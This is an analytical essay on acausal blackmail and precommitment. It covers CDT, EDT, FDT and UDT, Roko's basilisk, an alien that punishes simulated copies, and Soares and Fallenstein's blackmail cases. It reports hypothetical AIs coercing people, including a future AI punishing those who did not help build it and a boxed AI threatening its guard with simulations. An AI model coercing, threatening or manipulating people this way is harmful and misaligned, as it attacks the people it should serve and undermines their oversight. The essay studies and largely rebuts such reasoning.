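# Acausal Blackmail and the Role of Precommitment in Decision Theory

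## Blackmail, prediction and precommitment

Acausal blackmail is a threat that nobody delivers and that the victim learns of only by reasoning. The victim reasons that a blackmailer might exist somewhere, would want a certain thing, and would punish people who thought of it and refused. The blackmailer in turn decides whether to threaten by predicting what the victim would do. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it wants and believes. Much of the debate has taken place on LessWrong, a web forum whose members have also proposed decision theories of their own. Some people have come away frightened, believing that they endangered themselves by failing to commit beforehand to a fixed way of acting. Judging whether any sound argument supports that belief requires a little game theory, which is easiest to learn from ordinary blackmail, where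 the two parties meet.

### Blackmail as a game

A blackmailer has found out something that would ruin its victim. It can threaten to publish or leave the victim alone, and a threatened victim can pay or refuse. The table shows the utility of each outcome for each side, which measures how much that side wants the outcome.

| | Victim would pay | Victim would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens | blackmailer +20, victim −20 | blackmailer −1, victim −50 |
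| Blackmailer makes no threat | both 0 | both 0 |

The −1 is the blackmailer's loss from follow-through, which means carrying out the threat after the victim has refused. Publishing takes effort, exposes the blackmailer and uses up a secret it could have kept selling. The blackmailer's figures come from *Can a pre commitment to not give in to blackmail be*, a question a reader posted on the LessWrong forum. In that question, the victim loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, but the reasoning is the same for any victim who would rather pay than suffer the consequences of refusing.

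Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, applied the same two-by-two frame to diplomacy and observed that threats are usually somewhat implausible because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off. *The game theory of blackmail*, a post on LessWrong, also uses this loss to distinguish blackmail from trade. Someone who would benefit from the harmful act anyway, and asks for compensation to refrain, is closer to offering a trade.

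The blackmailer's choice then depends on p, the probability they assign to the victim paying. A threat earns 20 with probability p and loses 1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is 20p − (1 − p), or 21p − 1. Making no threat earns 0, so the blackmailer does better by threatening whenever p is greater than 1/21, a little under 5%.

A refusal policy, which means never giving in to blackmail whatever the threat, protects the victim only if the blackmailer expects the victim to keep to it at least 20 times in 21. Refusing less reliably than this is worse than always paying. A victim who refuses nine times in ten is still threatened and loses 47 on average, while one who always pays loses 20. If the blackmailer judges the victim accurately, raising reliability from 95% to 96% reduces the victim's expected loss from 48.5 to zero.

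The threshold depends on the payoffs, though. If the blackmailer gains g from payment and loses c by carrying out the threat, the threshold is c/(g + c). It is only 1 in 21 in the table because c is so small relative to g. In the example that *The game theory of blackmail* uses, the blackmailer gains only 1 from payment and loses 10 by carrying out the threat, so a threat makes sense only if it thinks the probability of payment is above 10 in 11. A victim who refuses even one time in ten is not worth threatening.

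### Precommitment and the temptation to break it

The usual proposal for making a victim almost certainly firm, rather than fairly firm, is precommitment: binding oneself in advance to a policy, so that one will follow it even when breaking it would be better for oneself. *Can a pre commitment to not give in to blackmail be* illustrates this with a newly elected mayor who has many dark secrets and many would-be blackmailers. The mayor has a hypnotist implant the suggestion never to give in to blackmail, and streams the session live. In the example, nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. This removes the column of the payoff table in which the victim gives in. The blackmailer now gets −1 for blackmailing and 0 for not, so it doesn't blackmail, and the mayor never has to refuse anyone.

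Both halves of the performance matter. Hypnosis without the livestream would leave the blackmailers' estimate of p where it was, and the mayor would face threats with no power to end them by paying. A livestream without the hypnosis would be a boast. (A blackmailer might visit the hypnotist too, as the same post goes on to imagine.)

Real commitments are weaker than the hypnotist's because, as the table shows, a victim who has already been threatened loses 50 by refusing and only 20 by paying. The policy of refusing was worth adopting because it would deter threats, but this time it has failed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this argument in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using the example of a victim who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. Schwarz stipulates that the situation will never recur, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. The blackmailer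 predicts people very reliably but not infallibly, so even a committed refuser could be blackmailed. Schwarz concludes, "Of course you should pay!", because the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Schwarz grants that agents with a reputation for refusing face blackmail less often, but denies that this gives them a reason to refuse once the blackmail is under way.

Decision theorists call it dynamic inconsistency when an agent, at the moment of action, wants something other than what it would earlier have bound itself to do. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the forum's reference pages, compares it to setting an alarm in the evening and snoozing it in the morning. Threateners have the same problem. In one of the entry's examples, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob steals something small. Carrying out the threat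 would now take effort and gain Alice nothing, so she lets it go. But Bob would not have stolen from her if he had thought she was the sort of person who follows through. Ellsberg lists four remedies for a threatener in this position. The first, which the mayor uses, is to bind oneself irrevocably.

### Newcomb's problem and four ways to answer it

A blackmailer can learn what the victim will do from a livestream, or by being very good at predicting people. Decision theorists study such prediction through Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she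 expected the agent to take that box alone, and she has already left.

The predictor studied the agent, so the choice and the contents correspond 99 times in 100, even though nothing the agent does now can cause the million to appear or vanish. Acausal dependence is this kind of link between an agent's choice and an event the choice does not cause. The main decision theories differ over how much it should count.

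Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. A CDT agent takes both boxes because, whether or not the million is there, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone. Since the predictor can foresee this reasoning, the agent usually finds the opaque box empty and leaves with $1,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had done. Learning that one had taken only the opaque box would mean a 99% chance of the million, worth $990,000 on average. Learning that one had taken both boxes would mean an expected $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes only the opaque box.

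Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), is that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. Anyone who sees one display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure what the other will display for the same sum, though neither acts on the other. The predictor similarly has a model of how the agent decides, so an agent who imagines deciding on one box has to imagine the predictor foreseeing it. An agent who follows FDT therefore takes one box too. FDT does not treat coincidental similarities this way. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

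Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that looks best before it takes its observations into account, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation it might meet. Dai first set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), describing a program that chooses its output by considering every place where a larger program calls it. LessWrong describes a UDT agent as one that acts as if it had already made all the commitments it would have liked to make. In Newcomb's problem, a policy of taking one box looks far better before the prediction than a policy of taking two, so a UDT agent takes one. Academic philosophers had asked a similar question earlier. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) cites Gauthier's 1989 work on what an agent would have wanted to commit to before the problem arose.

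Followers of CDT would bind themselves to take one box if they could do so before the predictor made her prediction, since the commitment would cause the million to be there. They disagree with followers of FDT and UDT about what an agent should do if she made no such commitment and now faces the boxes. The disagreement is sharper if both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Followers of CDT and EDT then take both boxes, while followers of FDT and UDT still leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving it on the ground that if precommitting to an act is rational, so is predictably behaving as though one had precommitted. Blackmail resembles the transparent version more than the original, because a victim who has received the blackmailer's letter already knows what the blackmailer decided.

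Philosophers have not settled the matter. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that the equivalent of taking two boxes is correct in two real-world problems that people have likened to Newcomb's problem: the Prisoner's Dilemma and the decision whether to vote in a large election.

### Blackmail without contact

In acausal blackmail, also called acausal extortion, the two sides exchange no messages. The threat is meant to influence a victim who learns of it only by reasoning about the blackmailer. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future AI punishes those who imagined it and did not help to create it.

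The reasoning that is supposed to trap the victim begins when the victim imagines an agent that wants something the victim could do. The victim then supposes that this agent can predict, as Newcomb's predictor can, how the victim will respond to the thought, and that it will punish a refusal and spare those who comply. If all of that is true, the victim has the same reason to comply as someone who has received a blackmail letter.

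Which link is acausal depends on where the blackmailer is. A blackmailer in the victim's future can find records of what the victim did, so a refusal can cause the punishment. But the punishment comes too late to cause anyone to comply, and can influence the victim only through the victim's expectation of it. If the blackmailer is in another universe, neither can causally affect the other.

A blackmailer of that second sort could reach its victim only through copies. *Is acausal extortion possible*, a question on LessWrong, describes a blackmailer that simulates the victim in such detail that the victim cannot tell whether they are the original or a copy, and so has a selfish reason to care what happens to the copies. One person replied that such a blackmailer would need a victim who had imagined it in enough detail to know its values, had considered that it might make copies and punish the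 disobedient ones, and would give in because they might be a copy.

The calculation from the ordinary game still applies. The blackmailer weighs what it would gain from payment against what it would lose by carrying out the threat, and it needs p to be above some threshold. But it now has to estimate p entirely from its model of the victim. The victim also has only a model from which to guess the blackmailer's demand, what it would lose by following through, and whether it exists at all. The mayor could show people a recording, but someone facing acausal blackmail can only be the kind of person who would refuse and hope that the blackmailer's model predicts this correctly.

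### Three readings of the thesis

People worry that failing to precommit to a policy makes suffering likely through acausal dependence. The policy is unspecified, and people have at least three different claims in mind.

Some mean a policy of refusal. An agent who has not committed to refuse leaves the blackmailer free to put p above the threshold, and so invites a threat that a committed agent would never face. This claim has the clearest mechanism of the three, since it is the blackmail game without the letter. But the game predicts only that uncommitted agents will be threatened, and punishment falls only on someone who attracts a threat and then refuses it anyway. *Is acausal extortion possible* accepts that committing to refuse would work in principle, but objects that humans cannot commit to anything with 100% certainty. That is surely true, but with the payoffs in the table a little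 over 95% is enough, and with a costlier threat much less is needed.

Others take commitment to mean obedience, so that the agent suffers for not having done what the blackmailer wanted and would be safe if it complied. *Are there any extremely strong arguments that acausal*, another LessWrong question, defends this view. The person asking does not claim to predict anything confidently, but thinks that the chance of a terrible outcome is more than negligible and that doing what the basilisk wants would drastically reduce it. The game supports the opposite advice for a potential victim, because readiness to comply is what makes a threat profitable. One answer to the question makes the same point, that people who act on thoughts about acausal extortion create the incentive for it. An argument that uncommitted agents are in danger therefore does not support complying unless it specifies which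 commitment they lack.

*Is acausal extortion possible* raises the worry that merely understanding the mechanism makes someone a target, even without any failure to commit, because a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening people who could never work out that they were under threat. If so, neither refusing nor complying would remove the danger. The premise is reasonable but does not support that conclusion. An agent must understand a threat in order to yield to it, but it can understand the threat perfectly well and still be very unlikely to yield. If the blackmailer predicts accurately, it will assign the same probability of yielding, p, close to zero, to a person who knows the whole argument and would ignore it as to a person who has never heard of it. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, an overview for anxious readers, includes among its hypotheses the idea that thinking about the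 subject makes people more vulnerable. Its short answer to whether they should worry is no, on the ground that acausal extortion does not work on humans.

### Raising a chance and making something likely

Each of these claims can start as the modest statement that some failure raises the chance of suffering and turn into the thesis's much stronger statement that the failure makes suffering likely. The blackmail game shows how large the difference can be. A victim whose reliability falls from 96% to 95% goes from facing no threat to facing a certain one, assuming there is a blackmailer with those payoffs and an accurate view of the victim. If the probability of such a blackmailer were one in a million, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the fall in reliability would raise the victim's chance of facing its threat from zero to one in a million.

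For suffering to be likely, there must be a blackmailer that can predict this particular victim, finds the threat worthwhile, has some way of reaching the victim, and follows through after a refusal. If each of these four conditions had a probability of one half, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 1 in 16, or about 6%. For the total to exceed one half, equally probable conditions would each need a probability above about 84%.

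The probabilities people offer vary enormously and do not come from calculations of this kind. *Are there any extremely strong arguments that acausal* says that even a 1% chance of punishment, rather than 50%, would be no reason for complacency. That argument rests on the size of the stakes, and a 1% chance is already well short of "likely". Someone replying recalls an earlier discussion in which Nate Soares, asked whether the relevant probability could be below one in 10^24, answered "Flatly: yes." That discussion assumed a superintelligence that knows humans cannot tell whether it would follow through.

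Copies make the word "likely" harder to define. In a large enough universe, a copy of almost anyone may be suffering almost anything somewhere. This settles little, so *Is acausal extortion possible* asks what share of the poster's possible future experiences would be bad. That share depends on measure, the weight given to a possible experience when judging how likely one is to have it. A forum reply argues that what happens to a person in a tiny part of reality is not very relevant to them. The poster answers that a blackmailer could make that part matter by running enough simulations. Even on the poster's way of counting, the thesis requires the punished copies to carry more measure than all the person's other possible futures combined.

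## The case that failing to precommit makes suffering likely

### Alice and Bob

The thesis grew out of an observation by Roko, the LessWrong user who gave Roko's basilisk its name, that an agent can apparently blackmail another agent who lives earlier. A reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, calls the earlier agent Alice and the later one Bob. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that nobody has run yet. Once Bob is running, he will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice knows this because she has read his source code. If she is also certain that Bob will exist one day, she seems to have no choice but to leave him the money, although he has never sent her a threat.

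Whether this works depends on how Bob makes decisions. If he follows CDT, it fails. By the time he runs, Alice has either paid or not paid, and punishing her would use up resources without changing that. Alice can see from his code that he won't punish her, so she doesn't pay.

A Bob who takes acausal dependence into account may reason differently, for the same reason that such an agent can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Under the entry's payoffs, each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it, even to someone playing against an exact copy of themselves. But two copies will make the same move, so they get either $10 each or $1 each, and an agent who takes this link into account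 cooperates. Alice knows Bob's code and is running something like a copy of him. If Bob were going to let her off, she would have foreseen it and kept the money, so he has a reason to be a program that punishes.

Alice's own policy also matters, so failing to precommit might hurt her. As in the blackmail game, a commitment to refuse would protect her if Bob could detect it. People who hold the thesis fear that they are like an Alice who made no such commitment. Unlike her, they don't have the blackmailer's source code and can't be certain that the blackmailer will exist.

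### Roko's argument of July 2010

On 23 July 2010, Roko posted an argument on LessWrong that put a benevolent superintelligent AI in Bob's place. The AI would pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), as Yudkowsky had proposed an AI should. CEV is roughly what people would want if they could improve their values by their own standards. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, preserves the argument's central passage.

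The argument starts from the more than 150,000 people who die every day. The AI could save many of them, so it would want to have existed sooner. It could not change the past, but if people in 2010 expected it to punish those who gave too little, they would give more towards building it safely, and it would arrive earlier. Roko therefore wrote that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (risks to humanity's survival) but gave less than all of their disposable income. It would not punish people who had never heard of these risks. People who had thought about this argument would be most at risk, because they were best able to model the AI's reasoning.

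In this passage, the AI is the one that precommits. The donors are at fault for giving too little, not for lacking a refusal policy. Roko also proposed a precommitment for donors, but it was a cheap way to comply. Many LessWrong users accepted the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A donor could buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to give any winnings to AI research. In some branch the donor would win and donate, which Roko thought would fulfill the donor's side of the bargain. Asked in the comments whether they were really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

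Rob Bensinger argues in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that Roko's post was meant as a case against building an AI based on CEV, because such an AI would punish people. People often describe the post instead as an attempt to frighten readers into donating. When a commenter objected that such threats were more likely to produce a mob with pitchforks than more donations, Roko agreed, sided with the mob, and suggested replacing CEV with something that could not use negative incentives on people working to reduce existential risk. Bensinger points out that someone who says one thing implies another may be arguing against the first. Even RationalWiki's article, which presents the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager, says Roko was partly trying to expose a flaw in CEV.

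Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments within four hours and banned the topic for about five years. In an angry reply, he told Roko that only thinking in sufficient detail about blackmail by superintelligences could give the superintelligences a motive to follow through, though he doubted that anyone knew enough detail to do this. Many outsiders took the deletion to mean that LessWrong's users, or at least its founder, believed the argument. Yudkowsky later denied ever having thought Roko was right about CEV. He said he deleted the post in case some unknown variant of the argument might work, since reading about such ideas could do nobody any good. He has also called the removal "a huge mistake".

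Accounts of the reception differ. *Roko's basilisk* reports that some commenters complained that reading the post had made their punishment more likely. Bensinger writes that other users promptly rejected Roko's basic points. The thread lasted four hours and could have contained both reactions. The Alignment Forum entry adds that writers who describe the fear as widespread on LessWrong have cited no evidence except the moderation. The ban is therefore poor evidence that the argument works.

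### An alien who runs copies

No human can read a superintelligence's code the way Alice could read Bob's. A later version of the argument, from the LessWrong question about whether acausal extortion is possible, tries to get round this. The poster was unsure how far to believe the argument. The thread must date from November 2022 or later, because one reply jokes about the downfall of the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried. A moderator said in the thread that a reassuring overview was on their to-do list, and that overview, *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, appeared on 23 May 2023.

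The blackmailer in this version is an alien in another branch of reality. It orders an obedient superintelligence to simulate other branches, including the victim's. In the simulation, the alien sees the victim realise that such an alien might exist. It then resolves to make a very large number of copies of the victim and punish them if the victim does not do a particular thing. The copies' experiences match the original's up to that point, so the victim may already be one of them. Stuart Armstrong had posted a similar argument on LessWrong in February 2010, in which an AI locked in a box threatens its guard with simulations.

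The alien is supposed to help because a human can model another limited mind more easily than a superintelligent one, which is plausible. But the victim has to model what the alien sees as well as what it thinks, and what the alien sees includes the victim modelling it. The victim also has no idea what the alien wants. The poster accepts that the demand could be almost anything, but argues that aliens' demands would not be random, because agents with very different goals tend to want some of the same means. Even so, no one could work out what to do on a given day from such a general tendency.

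The poster replies that a policy of refusal still leaves the alien something to gain by threatening, however little, because if every possible outcome happens somewhere, some copies of even the firmest refuser give in. This overlooks what the alien loses by threatening the copies that refuse. In the blackmail game, payment is worth 20 to the blackmailer and following through loses it 1, so a victim who gives in one time in a thousand brings it an average loss of about 0.98 per threat. A few copies giving in would make threats worthwhile only if the alien counted the loss from following through as almost nothing. It might do so if it cares about every branch in proportion to its measure and its own branch has very little, but the poster does not show that aliens would count this way.

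*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* describes a variant without a blackmailer. Someone asks whether they should do all they can to create a simulated observer who faces this same question and suffers for answering no. Anyone who asks might already be that observer, so answering yes seems safer. Refusing blackmail doesn't help here because nobody is making a threat. But only people who answer yes would create such observers, so if everyone who reasons this way gives the same answer, and that answer is no, none of them will create one. The variant is related to the claim that failing to precommit makes suffering likely, but it isn't an example of it, because the danger doesn't come from the lack of an earlier commitment.

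### The claim that it is too late to commit

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post by a user called Horosphere, is the version closest to the thesis. It is later than the moderator's overview, since it disputes the consensus that acausal extortion "does not work on humans". A few months before posting it, Horosphere had asked the forum for extremely strong arguments against the danger. Horosphere has since withdrawn many comments from the site, so the post is best read as Horosphere's view at the time.

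Horosphere replaces Roko's benevolent AI as the blackmailer with any future superintelligence that can achieve its goals only if it exists. This includes far more possible AIs than CEV does. Such an AI would adopt a policy of punishing people who understood the argument and did not help, because the policy would bring it into existence in more possible worlds. It would not need to know each person. It might search old records for individuals, but it might also simulate roughly average human minds having the same thoughts, or whole classes of similar minds.

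Horosphere wrote the post for readers who have thought about the basilisk so much that they no longer trust themselves to ignore it, and warns anyone who has successfully committed to refuse not to read it. Horosphere suggests that past some point, trying to return to ignorance may only make things worse. Someone past that point may have learned too late that they should have committed to refuse, and Horosphere thinks it very unlikely that they could free themselves by then committing to stop thinking about the basilisk. Horosphere describes a similar path of their own. They first dismissed the basilisk, with some unease, for the reason CDT gives, but it began to make sense to them after they learned about FDT.

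Thinking about the blackmail before deciding does not seem to make it too late to refuse. A predictor in a Newcomb problem forecasts the choice the agent eventually makes. If a person worries for a year and then refuses, an accurate predictor would have foreseen both the worry and the refusal. Under FDT, the theory that made the basilisk persuasive to Horosphere, what matters is the output of the person's decision procedure, and the procedure has no output until the person decides. A late decision could still be less reliable than an early one, which would leave p, the blackmailer's estimate of the chance that the victim pays, higher than it might have been. But this is a difference of degree, and it does not set a time after which refusing is useless.

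A blackmailer that targets classes of people would be harder to escape. If it cannot tell the members of a class apart, then with the payoffs in the blackmail game it needs a little under 5% of them to comply, so five compliers in a hundred would expose the other ninety-five, however firmly they refuse. As evidence that the share is not negligible, Horosphere notes that many people remain disturbed by the idea, though being disturbed is very different from complying. Targeting classes makes the danger look worse, but it weakens the link with precommitment. If the blackmailer punishes refusers as a class, someone who committed to refuse years ago is no safer than someone who never did.

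### The argument as premises

None of these writers states the whole argument in one place. Put together at its strongest, it runs as follows.

1. A blackmailer exists, or will exist, that wants something a certain person could do and has the power to punish that person or copies of them.
2. The blackmailer can predict how the person would respond to the thought of a threat, and the person can work out enough about the blackmailer for the threat to influence them.
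3. Threatening people of this kind gains the blackmailer more than it costs, so it adopts a policy of doing so and follows through when they refuse.
4. The blackmailer would have left the person alone if they had committed to refuse before thinking the matter through. They did not, and committing now would not make them safe.
5. The punished copies carry so much measure that the person should expect to be one of them.

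If all five are true, failing to precommit makes the person's suffering likely. The first four alone yield something weaker, that the failure raises the chance of suffering by some amount, because "a blackmailer exists" may mean only that one exists in some very thin part of reality. Roko's post supplies the first three, with an AI as the blackmailer. The fourth is Horosphere's, and the fifth comes from the alien's copies. Horosphere does without the fifth and relies on a different step:

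- 5*. Even a very small chance of a bad enough punishment outweighs everything else.

Critics have disputed most of these premises. Yudkowsky, for example, has denied that humans know enough about any such AI for the second premise to hold. He has also argued against the third, saying that an AI would prefer to have people believe in the threat without spending resources to carry it out. Others object to the first premise because there could be many rival blackmailers with opposite demands. The step from a possible threat to a likely one depends on the fifth premise or its replacement.

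### Counting copies

The person who proposed the alien scenario says it is certain to happen if the many-worlds interpretation is correct. But in that sense the alien is equally certain to leave its target in peace in some branch, so the argument depends on how many copies the alien can fit into a branch of tiny measure.

The argument works only if every copy counts with the full measure of the branch it is in, and the poster gives no reason to prefer this to dividing the measure among the copies. Let the person's ordinary life have a measure of 1, and let all the branches containing such aliens have a combined measure of one in a trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration. If every copy counts with its branch's full measure, the copies outweigh the ordinary life once each alien runs more than a trillion of them. If the copies in a branch share its measure, their total never exceeds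 one in a trillion, however many the alien makes.

Even on that way of counting, each alien has to run more copies as the measure shrinks. At a measure of one in 10^30, it would need more than 10^30. The poster assumes the alien can make arbitrarily many, but real computers have limits, and nobody has estimated the measure of such branches or the computing power available in them. Any copies that other simulators run for harmless reasons would also count toward the total on the other side.

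The argument also works only if the person it is aimed at cares about a copy's suffering. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* traces the fear to a view, common on LessWrong, that an exact copy of someone is that person, and concludes that the threat means nothing to anyone who rejects this view. That is a good reply to a threat to rebuild people long after their deaths and punish the replicas. It works less well against the alien, because a person who might already be a copy doesn't need to identify with anyone else to be afraid. They only need to accept that a simulation could have experiences just like theirs.

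Finally, the measure has to depend on the failure to precommit. When critics pointed out that different aliens would make conflicting demands, the poster replied that this only means the victim will be punished whatever they do. If so, suffering might be likely, but not because of anything the victim failed to do.

### Extreme stakes

In a reply to a commenter, Horosphere says that nobody can rule out punishment or treat its probability as negligible, but does not claim that it is probable. In the post, Horosphere asks readers to imagine giving the basilisk a probability of 0.1%, living as though it didn't exist, and then being punished. Horosphere thinks they would conclude that they had not understood the risk. The 0.1% figure is illustrative, not an estimate.

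As with the 1% chance mentioned earlier, the severity of the punishment does not make it more likely, so this step cannot support the claim that suffering is likely. Roko's own estimate does not support that claim either. Some months after the post, Roko regretted having come across ideas that could do a person so much harm, and put the probability at "1/500 type numbers", a rough impression of about 0.2%.

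The severity of a punishment could give someone a reason to act even if the punishment is unlikely, just as people buy fire insurance without thinking a fire likely. That is a different conclusion from the thesis that failing to precommit makes suffering likely. Whether acting is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the chance of punishment. Suppose punishment would mean losing 1,000,000 units of utility, complying would mean losing 500, and someone who refuses has a 0.1% chance of being punished. The expected loss from refusing is 1,000 units, so complying is worthwhile only if it removes more than half of that chance. If the punishment is a thousand times worse, complying is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than one in two million.

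If the punishment is bad enough, any reduction in its probability can seem to justify any sacrifice. But if complying raised that probability by one in two million, perhaps because blackmailers threaten people who comply, that would be as strong a reason to refuse as an equal reduction would be to comply. So anyone relying on the stakes has to know whether complying raises or lowers a minute probability, and the size of the punishment doesn't show which.

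Philosophers know this difficulty from Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. The anthropologist Beth Singler compares the wager with Roko's basilisk in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). A closer parallel is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and claims that refusing would have consequences so enormous that they seem to matter however improbable they are. Horosphere replies that the mugger's story is arbitrary, and that an equally plausible story with a good ending cancels it out. The basilisk would be an AI that humans build on this planet, perhaps within a few decades, with a motive that people can understand. This is a fair reason to take the basilisk more seriously than the mugger, but it does not establish a probability or show that complying would lower it.

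The appeal to regret is also weak because it asks people to judge their policy from the one case in a thousand where it went badly. The argument depends on a family of decision theories that includes UDT, and UDT rules out judging a policy that way. It counts the bad case at its full severity, but with a weight of one in a thousand. People who complied and were never in danger would also have regrets, particularly if they had helped to build something harmful.

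Horosphere nevertheless concludes that a rational person who has thought about the basilisk at length, and never committed to refuse, would comply by trying to speed up the development of AI in the hope of a milder punishment. Horosphere accepts that this would be bad but thinks the alternative is worse. The post contains no estimate of how much complying would reduce the chance of suffering.

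## The view that a rational agent refuses without precommitting

The people who developed UDT and FDT start from the same theories as Horosphere and reach the opposite conclusion. In their view, a rational agent compares policies whenever it makes a decision, and refusing is the best policy against a blackmailer who predicts well. The agent needs no separate act of precommitment, even if it first works this out after a threat arrives.

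Dai's 2009 post on UDT contains the main idea. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies it to blackmail. The victims in the paper are computer programs, because a blackmailer can read and run a program's source code.

### Counterfactual blackmail

In counterfactual blackmail, the simplest of their cases, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. An AI researcher known for honesty has obtained the agent's source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus activates after a day unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

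Suppose the agent follows CDT and learns that the virus has been released. Paying costs $100 million, refusing costs $150 million, and nothing the agent does now can undo the release, so it pays. The researcher can foresee this and therefore releases the virus. If the agent were the kind that refuses, the researcher would not have released the virus and the agent would have lost nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein's remedy is policy selection, which means comparing policies instead of single acts. The agent can have a policy of paying if it learns that the virus is out, or a policy of refusing. It evaluates both as if it did not yet know whether the virus was out. If its policy is to pay, the researcher releases the virus and the agent loses $100 million. If its policy is to refuse, the researcher does nothing and the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore picks refusal and applies that policy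 to what it has actually observed, so it refuses even if the virus is already out.

Refusing after seeing the virus seems to ignore the most important fact in the situation. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the researcher predicted the agent's choice by working out what it would do on seeing the virus. The agent should therefore act as if it can't tell whether it is seeing a real virus or is only part of that prediction. If it is part of the prediction, its answer determines whether the researcher ever releases the virus.

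They also argue more generally that an agent that selects policies does no worse for having the wider choice, because it can always select the policy of responding to each observation exactly as CDT would, while an agent that always takes its observations as fixed cannot imitate a policy selector in the same way. This is correct if one judges agents by the average result expected before they observe anything, but defenders of CDT reject that standard.

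*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates two changes involved in policy selection. The agent must choose a rule instead of an act, and it must stop treating its observations as given while it chooses. The first change achieves nothing without the second, because if the agent takes the virus's release as settled, the best rule is still to pay.

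MacDermott and colleagues also calculate what precommitment is worth in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. On average, an agent that follows CDT or EDT wins about $11,000, while one that has precommitted to taking a single box whenever it sees the million wins $990,010. An agent that never precommitted but chooses as if it had also wins $990,010.

### Retro blackmail

As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would bind itself in advance if it could, and would pay for the chance if it learned that someone was about to steal its source code. One early and sufficiently general commitment might seem to solve its problem for good.

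Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, since the copy would then cooperate too and each would get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it would turn down the same rewrite, because it can no longer causally affect what the copy does. CDT therefore gives an agent a reason to change itself to influence people who will study it later, but not people whose information about it predates the change.

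Retro blackmail exploits this. The virus and the sums of money are the same as before, but events happen in this order:

1. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code.
2. The agent, which knows the situation, gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse.
3. The researcher, who knows about that chance, predicts from the original code what the agent will do, and releases the virus only if confident of payment.
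4. If the virus is out, the agent pays or refuses.

The agent would benefit from taking the chance to rewrite itself, because the researcher could then work out from the original code that it would do so, and would leave it alone. But a CDT agent turns the chance down because it regards the researcher's prediction as a fact about a separate copy, run from the old code, which it cannot influence. The table shows the agent's losses as it sees them, in millions of dollars.

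| | Researcher predicts a rewrite | Researcher predicts no rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Agent rewrites itself | 0 | −150 |
| Agent does not | 0 | −100 |

If the researcher predicts that the agent will rewrite itself, the agent is safe whether or not it does. If the researcher predicts no rewrite, he releases the virus, and an agent that has rewritten itself must refuse to pay and lose $150 million instead of paying $100 million. The rewrite never helps and sometimes hurts, so the agent declines it. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects the money.

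The agent might even pay to avoid the rewrite. If it is certain that its copy would decline, it expects the rewrite to cost an extra $50 million, and Soares and Fallenstein say that it would pay $49 million to prevent this. Including the $100 million for the blackmailer, it would then pay $149 million, less than the $150 million it expects to lose if rewritten. An agent that thought its copy equally likely to accept or decline would pay at most $25 million. Offering the rewrite even before the researcher has the code doesn't help, as long as the researcher is going to use the original version.

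Policy selection alone does not make a CDT agent refuse either. A CDT agent that compares policies still takes the copy's behaviour as fixed, so it still pays. MacDermott and colleagues find a similar result in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a policy-selecting version of CDT defects against its twin.

The agent must also accept that its choice determines the output of its algorithm wherever anyone runs it, as with the two calculators in Paris and Tokyo. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn arrived at this idea independently. An agent that accepts it reasons that its copy faces the same question and will answer it the same way. Only two cells of the table are then possible. Either both rewrite themselves and the agent loses nothing, or neither does and it loses $100 million, so the agent accepts the rewrite.

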